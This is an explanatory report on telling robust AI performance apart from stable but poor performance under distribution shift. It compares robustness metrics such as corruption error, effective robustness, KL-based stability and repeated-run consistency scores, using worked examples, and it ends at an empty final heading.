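# Telling robust AI performance from stalled performance under changing conditions

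## What can a flat performance curve mean?

An AI system is robust if it keeps working when its conditions change. Evaluators usually check this by testing the system twice, once in the conditions its developers had in mind and once after something has changed, such as the wording of the questions, the camera used to take the images, or the habits of the customers whose purchases the system forecasts. If the two scores are about the same, the natural reading is that the system copes with the change, but it may also have been failing both before and after.

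Most measures of robustness compare one score with another, without showing how good either score was. The evaluator has to consider the level of performance separately. Several published definitions of robustness leave that level out, some of them on purpose.

### What changes

Researchers call the change a distribution shift: a difference between the data or conditions for which developers built or first tested a system and those it now meets. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, put this formally. Write X for the input and Y for the right answer, and let the probability distribution P(X, Y) give how often each pairing of the two turns up. A shift has occurred when

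P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y).

For example, a recommender system might learn from users in the United States and then serve users in other countries, whose tastes may differ.

The two sides can differ for several reasons, and *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) names the main ones. In covariate shift the inputs change: a model that reads X-rays meets images from a new scanner. In prior probability shift, or label shift, the class frequencies change: an epidemic doubles the share of patients who have the disease. In concept shift the relation between input and right answer changes, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, describe a model that learned in 2020 to detect COVID-19 from symptoms such as a dry cough and a lost sense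 of smell, and then met the variants of 2022, in which those symptoms were less common. (They file the case under label shift, but what has moved is the link between symptoms and illness, so it fits concept shift better.)

How to read a flat curve depends on the kind of shift. After covariate shift, the correct answer to any given input stays the same, so the user wants steady answers. After concept shift, a system that keeps giving its old answers will be wrong wherever the correct answer has changed.

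Some shifts are also too large for any system. As Yu and colleagues point out, no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so a poor score after a change does not by itself show a fault in the system. The score is stronger evidence of a fault if somebody could have done better. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses image collections whose labels people had checked, and cites an experiment in which humans did about equally well on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and on ImageNetV2, a later replication of it. The models all did worse on the replication, so that shortfall comes from the models.

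### Three systems and a constant answer

Suppose an evaluator gives three systems 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each, then another 400 under changed conditions. Direct performance is how often, or how well, a system does the task in a given condition. Here it is the share of right answers. The evaluator also tests a short program that ignores the questions and always picks option B. Each option is correct equally often.

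| Entrant | Original condition | Changed condition | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 360 right (90%) | 336 right (84%) | −6 points |
| System B | 368 right (92%) | 280 right (70%) | −22 points |
| System C | 112 right (28%) | 108 right (27%) | −1 point |
| Constant answer | 100 right (25%) | 100 right (25%) | 0 points |

If the evaluator ranks the entrants by how little they lost, the constant answer comes first, followed by C, A and B. Ranking them by how many questions they got right after the change nearly reverses this order, with B answering 172 more questions correctly than C.

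C's scores need to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. Guessing on 400 questions would give 100 right answers on average, typically varying by about nine in either direction (the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.7). C's 112 is slightly outside that range and its 108 is within it, so C may be doing slightly better than guessing or no better at all.

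C's original score was three points above chance, so even a change that wiped out all its ability on the task would have lowered its score by only about three points. B started 67 points above chance and fell by 22. Statisticians call it a floor effect when a score is so close to its minimum that it can hardly fall. A system can score below chance if something systematically misleads it, but a system that is only guessing will score at about chance.

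Floor effects also turn up in real tests. ImageNet-A includes only pictures that one well-known model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on it against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Models weaker than ResNet-50 on the ordinary images all scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models the scores climbed steeply. Anyone who compared the weaker models on ImageNet-A alone would see a nearly flat line and learn very little about which was better.

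The constant-answer program is the extreme case. It is perfectly stable, if stability means how little a system's scores or outputs vary across conditions, wordings or repeated runs, whether they are good or bad. An evaluator can translate the questions, scramble them or replace them with unrelated text, and the program will still score 25%. Freiesleben and Grote describe robustness as "trivially given" in cases like this, where what changes has no causal effect on what should stay stable.

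One kind of change, label shift, does change the program's score. If the new answer key makes B the right option in 160 of the 400 questions, the score rises to 40%, even though the program has not improved at anything. So a rising curve, like a flat one, is not always evidence of ability.

### When time runs along the bottom of the chart

A, B and C are fixed systems, so nobody retrains them between the two tests, and the horizontal axis of their chart lists conditions. C shows what stalled performance looks like on such a chart. "Stalled performance" here describes performance that stays poor across conditions or does not recover with further experience. It is not an established technical term.

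The part about experience concerns systems that keep learning. Suppose a model forecasts demand for a shop and updates itself every week. Its forecasts are right 88% of the time until a competitor opens next door. Accuracy then drops to 55% and is still there ten weeks later. After the drop, the curve is as flat as C's, but this system used to work, which C never did, and ten weeks of new data haven't improved it. The fault may lie in how it updates, or the new market may be harder to forecast. Finding out which requires comparing its accuracy with what another model could achieve in the same market.

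Now suppose the same forecaster recovers, scoring 88, 55, 68, 79, 86 and 88 over six weeks. Its scores have a range of 33 points, compared with one point for C, and C looks far better on any measure of variation. An evaluator who tests only in the week after the competitor opens records a collapse. One who averages the six weeks gets 77%, which describes neither the bad week nor the recovered system. Only the whole series shows that the forecaster's performance fell and then recovered.

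*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a separate term, resilience, for the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to what should be evaluated in systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory. Even if a system recovers, the dip may still be unacceptable in some settings, such as a hospital that may not be able to tolerate the four bad weeks a shop could.

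### Can a uniformly poor model be robust?

*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of image recognition under distribution shift, defines robustness as consistency between a model's errors in training and in testing. It calls robustness "orthogonal to performance" and states that a model with very poor scores in both training and testing can still count as robust. C therefore counts as robust under the survey's definition.

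Other definitions count C as robust without discussing cases like it. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines robustness as the difference between a system's results before and after a disturbance to its data, learning program or software framework. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), another survey, quotes a definition that requires "little or no decline". The international standard that NIST cites refers to a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance", and C meets that definition. NIST also describes robustness as a goal for "appropriate system functionality", and C has almost none, but this description is commentary on the definition, not part of it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the glossary of NIST's newer draft on benchmark testing keeps the bare definition.

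There is a decent argument for leaving the level of performance out of a robustness measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This would have been hard to see with a reliability measure that rose automatically with accuracy. They therefore define their reliability dimensions, including robustness, as independent of raw capability, and hold that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope". This seems right as a rule for designing measurements, but it is weaker support for calling C robust than it appears, because an envelope is a range of tasks that a system handles well, and nobody has shown that C has one.

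Adhikarla and colleagues declare performance irrelevant to robustness, but shortly afterwards they write that robustness points to a deeper and more meaningful understanding of the task and makes a model more trustworthy. These claims conflict, because a program that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust in the first sense and understands nothing. They need to give up one of the claims or use separate words for the two senses of robustness.

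Freiesleben and Grote take the other side, though less cleanly than one might expect. For them robustness relates a target (here the score) to a modifier (here the test condition). The target is robust if it stays within a set tolerance α under every change in a specified domain D:

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for all m in D,

where T is the target, M the modifier, do(M = m) means setting the modifier to m, and d measures the distance between the two results. Put the table's numbers in with a tolerance of five points. The constant answer passes, C passes and A, with its six-point drop, fails. The formula on its own is therefore no barrier to a useless system.

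The barrier comes later in their paper, where they argue that good performance on unseen data from the original distribution is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that analyzing a model's robustness is only meaningful once it performs well enough on such data. They remark that a model that fails even under its original conditions has more serious problems than a lack of robustness. They also grant that the concept of robustness applies generally, so their disagreement with someone who calls C robust is partly about whether C's robustness was worth assessing.

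Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, build on this account and adopt the same necessary condition. They call a deployed model robust if the specified changes do not push its predictive performance below a permitted tolerance level. Read most literally, that level is a minimum score. If the minimum is 80%, A passes while B and C fail, which is a far more sensible result than the five-point tolerance gave. But they also speak of maintaining performance "to a certain degree", which could be read as a limit on the drop, and C would then pass again.

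The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. C therefore could not satisfy the law by being steady alone. The Act lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, so it does not settle what "robustness" means. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system's category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

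*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* raises a different objection, that measuring robustness through task scores such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. That may be true, but if a robustness measure ignored task performance, we would still need an accuracy figure to tell C from a working system.

In this report, robustness means keeping useful performance when conditions change, which requires performance to be both stable and adequate. The main reason for this definition is that people use robustness results to decide whether they can rely on a system. Defining robustness as stability alone will mislead them, because it ranks a program that never reads the question above one that gets 84% right. Little is lost, since the word "stable" still covers what Adhikarla and colleagues say about a uniformly poor model.

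A person, not a formula, has to decide what counts as adequate. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement, and Ben Braiek and Khomh observe that a tool for clinical decisions warrants much less tolerance than a spam filter. Suppose the user of the 400-question systems needs a score of at least 80% and can accept a drop of up to ten points. Then A is robust, B fails both requirements, and C is stable but not good enough to use. If 60% were enough, B would be adequate in both conditions, and its only fault would be the size of its drop. An engineer could reasonably start by asking what in the new conditions lowers B's score, but there would be little point in asking that about C, because its score is stable.

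## How can robustness be measured apart from accuracy?

Systems that are more accurate under the original conditions usually also score higher after a distribution shift. Suppose a developer adds a technique meant to help a model with blurry photographs, and its score on them goes up. The technique may have made the model better at handling blur, or just better at recognising objects in general. Researchers have therefore devised measures that remove the effect of general accuracy, but these can make a system look good even if it performed poorly before the shift.

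### Four scores from the same two tests

Write acc₁ for accuracy in the original condition, acc₂ for accuracy in the changed condition and c for the chance level. The simplest measures need nothing else:

- accuracy under shift = acc₂
- absolute drop = acc₁ − acc₂
- retention ratio = acc₂ / acc₁
- chance-corrected ratio = (acc₂ − c) / (acc₁ − c)

The table gives all four for the entrants in the 400-question test, where c is 25%.

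| Entrant | Accuracy under shift | Absolute drop | Retention ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 84% | 6 points | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| System B | 70% | 22 points | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| System C | 27% | 1 point | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Constant answer | 25% | 0 points | 1.00 | undefined (0/0) |

Accuracy under shift is what users will experience, and it is enough for choosing between A, B and C, but it does not measure the effect of the shift. A system that scores 70% under shift may have scored 92% before the shift or 70% all along, and an engineer would look for different faults in each case.

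The absolute drop in accuracy shows how many more errors a system makes when conditions change. B's drop of 22 points means 88 more wrong answers in every 400, which an operator can convert into a cost. But this measure makes C look more robust than it is, because C had almost no ability to lose.

The retention ratio measures the loss relative to the starting score. This helps when systems start at different levels, since a ten-point drop is a larger proportional loss from 40% than from 90%. But the ratio is misleading on tests where guessing earns marks. If C lost all its ability, it would still score about 25% by guessing, giving it a ratio of 25/28 = 0.89. B's ratio is only 0.76, even though it still answers most questions correctly. The problem is worse with two-option questions, where a system that falls from 60% to 50% is doing no better than chance but has a retention ratio of 0.83.

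Subtracting chance removes the marks expected from guessing. The coin-like system now gets (50 − 50)/(60 − 50) = 0, and C moves from first of the three systems to last. But B and C are practically tied, at 0.672 and 0.667 to three decimal places, even though B has 280 right answers and C has 108. C's ratio compares only eight right answers above chance after the change with twelve before it. Four more right answers after the change would have raised the ratio to 1.00, and four fewer would have cut it to 0.33. A system that scored 24% and then 23%, both below chance, would get (−2)/(−1) = 2, as if its ability had doubled.

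The chance level can also change, as it did for the constant-answer program when option B became correct 40% of the time. An evaluator would then have to subtract 25 percentage points from the first score and 40 from the second. It seems sensible to compute the corrected ratio only for systems that start clearly above chance, and to report both accuracies with it.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, had to combine many changed conditions into one score. They altered ImageNet pictures by computer in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some of these corruptions are much harder to cope with than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012:

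CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet),

where E_{s,c} is the share of pictures a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet gets 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's can give the same error rate different scores under different corruptions. AlexNet's average error was 88.6% with Gaussian noise and 56.5% with altered brightness. A model that gets half the pictures wrong under both therefore has a corruption error of 56 for noise, far better than AlexNet, and 88 for brightness, only a little better. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do, which is true for setting the scale, but a different baseline would change how much each corruption counts in the average.

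Since mCE uses total error, it is a form of accuracy under shift. To measure the decline alone, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error on clean pictures first:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)).

ResNet-50 had a much better mCE than AlexNet but a slightly worse relative mCE. Its error rose 47 points, from 23.9% on clean pictures to about 71% under Gaussian noise, while AlexNet's rose 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50 still made far fewer errors with the noise, but because its error rose slightly more, its relative corruption error for noise was 104. Over all 15 corruptions, its mCE was 76.7 and its relative mCE was 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

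This conclusion depends on measuring the decline by subtraction. The reported figures for the separate corruptions imply that AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 21% on average, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%. These drops are nearly equal, at 35 and 37 points. But the retention ratios are 0.37 for AlexNet and 0.51 for ResNet-50, so by that measure ResNet-50 was clearly more robust. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, and it lost most of it under the harshest corruptions. Its average error was 92.3% under impulse noise, the digital version of salt-and-pepper specks.

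A program that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9% whether or not the pictures are corrupted. Its relative mCE is therefore 0, the best possible score for a model that does no better on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. But its ordinary mCE would be about 129, worse than that of any network Hendrycks and Dietterich list.

The relative score is more informative when the models being compared have similar clean errors. DenseNet-121's error rate on clean pictures was 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) were both better. The difference in clean error is too small to explain DenseNet-121's smaller decline.

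### Comparing a model with others of the same accuracy

Taori and colleagues tried to account for unequal starting accuracies by asking what a model of a given accuracy would normally score after the shift. They open with one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model's lead shrinks from ten points to one, and they would like to call the first model more robust.

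To put a number on this they tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. They took the 78 models that researchers had trained in the standard way, with no special measures for robustness, and plotted each one's accuracy under a shift against its original accuracy. The points fell close to a straight line once they had rescaled both axes with the logit function,

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The rescaling stretches the ends of the axis, where accuracy runs up against 0% or 100%. For ImageNetV2, the replication of the ImageNet test, the fit was almost perfect (r² = 1.00, where 1 means that every point lies on the line). It was looser for some sets of video frames, down to 0.83.

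The line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy under shift to expect from an ordinary model whose original accuracy is x. Effective robustness is the distance above or below it:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Suppose, for simplicity, that a shift halves the odds of a right answer for ordinary models. An ordinary model with 80% accuracy before the shift has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. At 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Effective robustness is a model's actual accuracy after the shift minus this expected accuracy. A model that drops from 80% to 75% therefore has an effective robustness of +8.3 points, and one that drops from 90% to 76% has −5.8.

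A technique can raise ρ and still make a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the treated model f′ directly with the untreated model f:

τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In adversarial training, developers train a model on pictures altered to mislead it. Taori and colleagues tested such models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which compares accuracy on chosen video frames with accuracy on the worst of the similar frames around each one. Effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models.

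A hypothetical example shows how a network can have a positive ρ and a negative τ. Suppose an ordinary network scores 80% on the chosen frames and 65% on the worst neighbouring ones, and after adversarial training it scores 66% and 57%. If ordinary networks that start at 66% usually fall to 50%, the trained network has ρ = +7 (57 − 50) and τ = −8 (57 − 65). It loses less accuracy than ordinary networks that start at the same level, but the original network is still better for recognising objects in video because it scores higher on both sets of frames. This is why Taori and colleagues want a useful technique to have positive values on both measures.

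Few models had both positive effective robustness (ρ) and positive relative robustness (τ). One network that combined adversarial training with internal noise filtering had ρ = 22.7 and τ = 5.7 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Robustness to artificial corruptions was also a poor predictor of robustness to real shifts. Across the models outside the standard group, the correlation between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

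A model can have positive values on both measures and low accuracy under shift. If a technique raises that accuracy from 10% to 16%, τ is +6 percentage points and ρ may well be positive too, but the model is still wrong 84% of the time.

Ranking by effective robustness alone can put C first. With the halved odds, the baseline is 81.8% for A, 85.2% for B and 16.3% for C. Subtracting these from the scores after the change gives +2.2 for A, −15.2 for B and +10.7 for C. C ranks first because its baseline is below 25%, and an ordinary model would not score that low because it could guess. If the evaluator first converts every accuracy to the share of the range above chance, (acc − c)/(1 − c), and then halves the odds, C's margin over its baseline shrinks to half a point, while A's is 1.6 points and B remains far below its baseline.

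With 1,000 classes, guessing scores close to zero, so this distortion hardly matters on the main ImageNet test. ImageNet-A has a different problem, a floor effect. Two models weaker than ResNet-50 that score 60% and 70% on ordinary pictures would both score near the chance level of 0.5% on ImageNet-A. Their drops would be about 59.5 and 69.5 points, so the weaker model would appear more robust although both fail on nearly every picture. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50.

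### Where the fitted line fails

Effective robustness is only as reliable as the fitted line it is measured from. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test how widely the linear pattern holds. Across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on a later reconstruction of it, the line fit with an R² of 0.997. For satellite pictures from later years, the R² was 0.984. Training a model for longer or on more pictures of the same kind only moved it along the line.

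They also offer a theory of why a line appears. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them apart a little in some random direction. For a classifier that draws a straight boundary between the clouds,

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations and serves much the same purpose as the logit. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one that guesses stays at 50%. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with so many dimensions it will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses.

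The argument assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. An attacker who chooses the shift after inspecting the model breaks this assumption, and training on additional data that happens to contain information about the shift may break it too. The linear relationship can also fail if the data clouds change shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. Noise that was the same in every direction gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures gave 0.93.

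The most troubling exception in their results is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models must detect whether a patch contains tumour. The models are tested on images from a hospital that contributed no training images. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A single baseline value for models with 95% accuracy would describe almost none of them, and their original accuracy did not indicate which would fail.

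Robustness is also hard to compare between models with different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the original test, but the ImageNet models did when the original test was made from YFCC pictures. Each group looked robust when the original test was unlike its training data, because it scored poorly on that test and the baseline therefore predicted low accuracy after the shift.

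This is close to the case of a stalled system, since a low first score makes the second look better. Shi and colleagues respond by predicting accuracy under shift from both original tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, expit is the inverse of the logit, and w_x, w_y and b come from the fit. In a similar comparison, between models that had learned from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models on the CIFAR-10 reconstruction fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. Shi and colleagues suggest that the same error may explain the surprising robustness that earlier work had found in CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures and their captions. Their method needs a test set to match each body of training data and many models to fit the baseline, so it becomes expensive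 as the number of training sets grows. It also presupposes that the evaluator knows what each model learned from.

The line relating original accuracy to accuracy after a shift can even slope downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no useful signal for the task, can be enough to make models with higher original accuracy do worse after the shift. The premise of effective robustness, that a better model is expected to keep some of its lead, then no longer holds.

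These experiments are now part of the history of image recognition, and their model rankings are not a guide to current systems. Evaluators still need to check the baseline before subtracting it. They need enough comparison models, with suitable training data and accuracies across the relevant range, and should check on the plot that the line fits the data before relying on it.

### How large a change can the system take?

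In another family of measures, the evaluator sets the lowest level of performance that meets a user's needs, then finds the smallest change in conditions that would push the system below it. Yu and colleagues include this kind of stability among the properties that evaluators can study without test data from the new conditions.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define it as

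I_y(P) = inf over Q of D_KL(Q ‖ P), subject to E_Q[R] ≥ y.

Here P is the original distribution and Q a possible new one. R is a loss, such as the error rate, E_Q[R] is its average under Q, and y is the largest acceptable average loss. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are the same. The infimum is the smallest divergence at which the average loss reaches y. A larger value of I means conditions must change more before the system's performance becomes unacceptable.

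Suppose every question in the 400-question test is either short or long, and conditions change so that long questions rise from 10% to 50% of the total. The average accuracies in the next table reproduce all the earlier scores. The user requires 80% accuracy, so y is an error rate of 20%.

| System | Accuracy on short questions | Accuracy on long questions | Share of long questions at which accuracy reaches 80% | Stability I |
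|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.5% | 76.5% | 77% | 1.25 |
| B | 97.5% | 42.5% | 32% | 0.18 |
| C | 28.25% | 25.75% | none | not defined |

A can withstand a much larger change than B. C has no stability value, because Namkoong and colleagues define stability only when the acceptable cost is at least as high as the system's present average cost, and C's error rate of 72% is already above the acceptable level. Applying the formula to C anyway would give a stability of zero, since no change is needed to exceed that level, so C's steady performance would not raise its score.

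This protection comes from the one-sided definition, which a similar measure, the s-value, lacks. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, look for the smallest shift that brings a statistical quantity to zero, where its sign would change, and report exp(−D_KL) for that shift. Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough, and they suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning. If this were applied to accuracy minus the required 80%, B would get 0.84, a warning, and A would get 0.29. But C's quantity is −52 points, so a low s-value for C would mean only that its failure is hard to reverse. An evaluator using the s-value this way therefore needs to check the sign first.

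The calculation also needs information about which questions tend to produce errors. If the evaluator records only whether each answer is right, the formula depends only on the original error rate, and B, with 8% errors, comes out more stable than A, with 10%. Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by letting R be the expected error given the variables that may change, here the length of the question. They tested the idea on two models trained on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare. The models' accuracy was nearly identical on other 2015 data but diverged widely in later years. Designs that the measure had rated more stable continued to perform well.

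Reweighting short and long questions covers only some kinds of change. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also allows the inputs themselves to change, as when a sensor adds noise. Its method assigns one penalty to altering an input and another to making some cases more common, then looks for the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises the error rate to the chosen limit. The result depends on the two penalties as well as the limit, and for deep neural networks the most damaging inputs are hard to compute.

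Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, fix the size of the change instead and estimate how bad performance could get. The evaluator chooses which variables may shift and what fraction of the cases to keep, and the method finds the subset of that size with the highest average loss. In the example, the worst fifth of the original questions consists of all the long ones and an equal number of short ones. On this subset, average accuracy is 84% for A, 70% for B and 27% for C. C's failure is obvious because the result is itself a level of performance. However, the evaluator must decide in advance how large a shift to expect, which Namkoong and colleagues consider harder than deciding how much error to tolerate.

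The ranking also depends on how much error the user tolerates. If the user had required 90% accuracy instead of 80%, B would rank above A. A would already be at the limit and have a stability of zero, while B would still meet the requirement after a small rise in the share of long questions, to about 14%.

Rare conditions also make robustness hard to measure. B's result depends heavily on its accuracy on long questions, and the original test contains only about 40 of them. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for losses with a long tail, estimates become less precise as the chosen limit moves further from ordinary performance, and that no method of estimation can avoid this. Reweighting cannot help with conditions that never occur in the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department data cannot be used to predict how a model will perform in intensive care, because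 some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

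## What does a consistency score say about a system that is often wrong?

A system's accuracy can stay the same while the questions it gets right change. Suppose a system gets 280 of 400 questions right, and gets 280 right again after somebody rewords them. It may have gotten the same 280 right both times, or it may have gotten 120 of those wrong and the 120 it had missed before right. In the second case, its result changed on 240 questions while its accuracy stayed at 70%.

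Customers notice when they ask the same question twice and get different answers, even if the system's average score is steady, so evaluators also measure consistency. They alter the input slightly, reword the question or run the same task again, and count how often the result stays the same. Several of these scores are calculated without an answer key, so a system can get full marks on them while being wrong every time.

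### Small changes and new wordings

For image recognition, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a companion to their corrupted pictures. They turned each picture into sequences of more than 30 frames in which little changes from one frame to the next. In one kind of sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which a network changes its label:

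FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σ_i Σ_{j≥2} 1[f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1})],

where m is the number of sequences, n the number of frames in each, f(x_j) the label for frame j, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. In sequences made with random noise, where neighbouring frames are unrelated, they compare each frame with the clean picture instead. Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and lower is better.

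In a 31-frame sequence showing a dog, one network labels 28 frames "dog" and three non-adjacent frames in the middle "wolf". It is right 90% of the time, but it changes its label six times in 30 steps, so its flip probability is 0.20. Another network labels every frame "teapot" and has a flip probability of 0, the best possible score.

For corrupted pictures, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often f(c(x)) = y, where c(x) is the corrupted picture and y is the right label. For small perturbations ε, they measure how often f(ε(x)) = f(x), which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. They treat these as distinct properties and also report error rates, so a reader of their benchmark could still identify the teapot network.

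The same issue arises when language models are tested with paraphrases. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research since 2019, describes two common procedures: giving a model several wordings of one question, or collecting several outputs from one wording. Researchers then usually score the answers in pairs and average over the pairs. If a model answers A to four wordings and B to a fifth, six of the ten pairs agree, for a score of 0.6. A stricter rule that requires all five answers to agree gives 0. Neither score depends on whether the right answer is A, B or something else.

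Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, and they note that a model can be consistent and factually wrong. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, first describe robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" under a change. Because of the "or", a model that never changes its wrong answer would count as robust. But they also say in their introduction that a model's other properties mean nothing if it cannot predict accurately, and the working definition they settle on includes accuracy.

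### Success and failure over repeated runs

For agents, evaluators often record only whether each run succeeded. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and we write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that peak and subtract the result from 1:

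1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)².

Outcome consistency is the average of this quantity over all T tasks, with each p_t being the success rate observed on task t:

C_out = (1/T) · Σ_t (2p_t − 1)².

An agent that always fails has p = 0 on every task, so its consistency score is (2p − 1)² = (−1)² = 1, which is perfect. Squaring removes the sign, so swapping successes and failures leaves the score unchanged. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on every task gets 0.36, the same as one that succeeds 80% of the time.

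The number of runs also matters. With only K runs per task, chance makes the observed success rate scatter around the true one, and this raises the score on average:

E[C_out] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

With five runs, the agent that succeeds 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.36 + 0.128 ≈ 0.49. A coin-flipper, whose score would be 0 with unlimited runs, has an expected score of 0.20. An evaluator can remove this bias by computing 1 − (K/(K − 1)) · (1 − C_out), which for the coin-flipper gives 1 − 1.25 × 0.80 = 0.

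Another way of summarising repeated runs uses a pair of scores. The score pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who created the customer-service test τ-bench. If the runs are independent, then for a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and the evaluator averages each over the tasks. The table compares five imaginary agents.

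| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency, unlimited runs | Outcome consistency, five runs (expected) | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds 20% of the time on every task | 20% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| Flips a coin on every task | 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
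| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last two agents show why consistency is worth measuring. They have the same success rate, but a business could give one of them the tasks it always solves and send the rest to a person, while the other might fail on any task.

Because pass^5 can never be higher than the success rate, an agent that usually fails cannot score well on it. Some evaluators instead treat the gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign of inconsistency. That gap is zero for an agent that always fails, so it has the same weakness as outcome consistency.

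### Fifteen agents, five runs each

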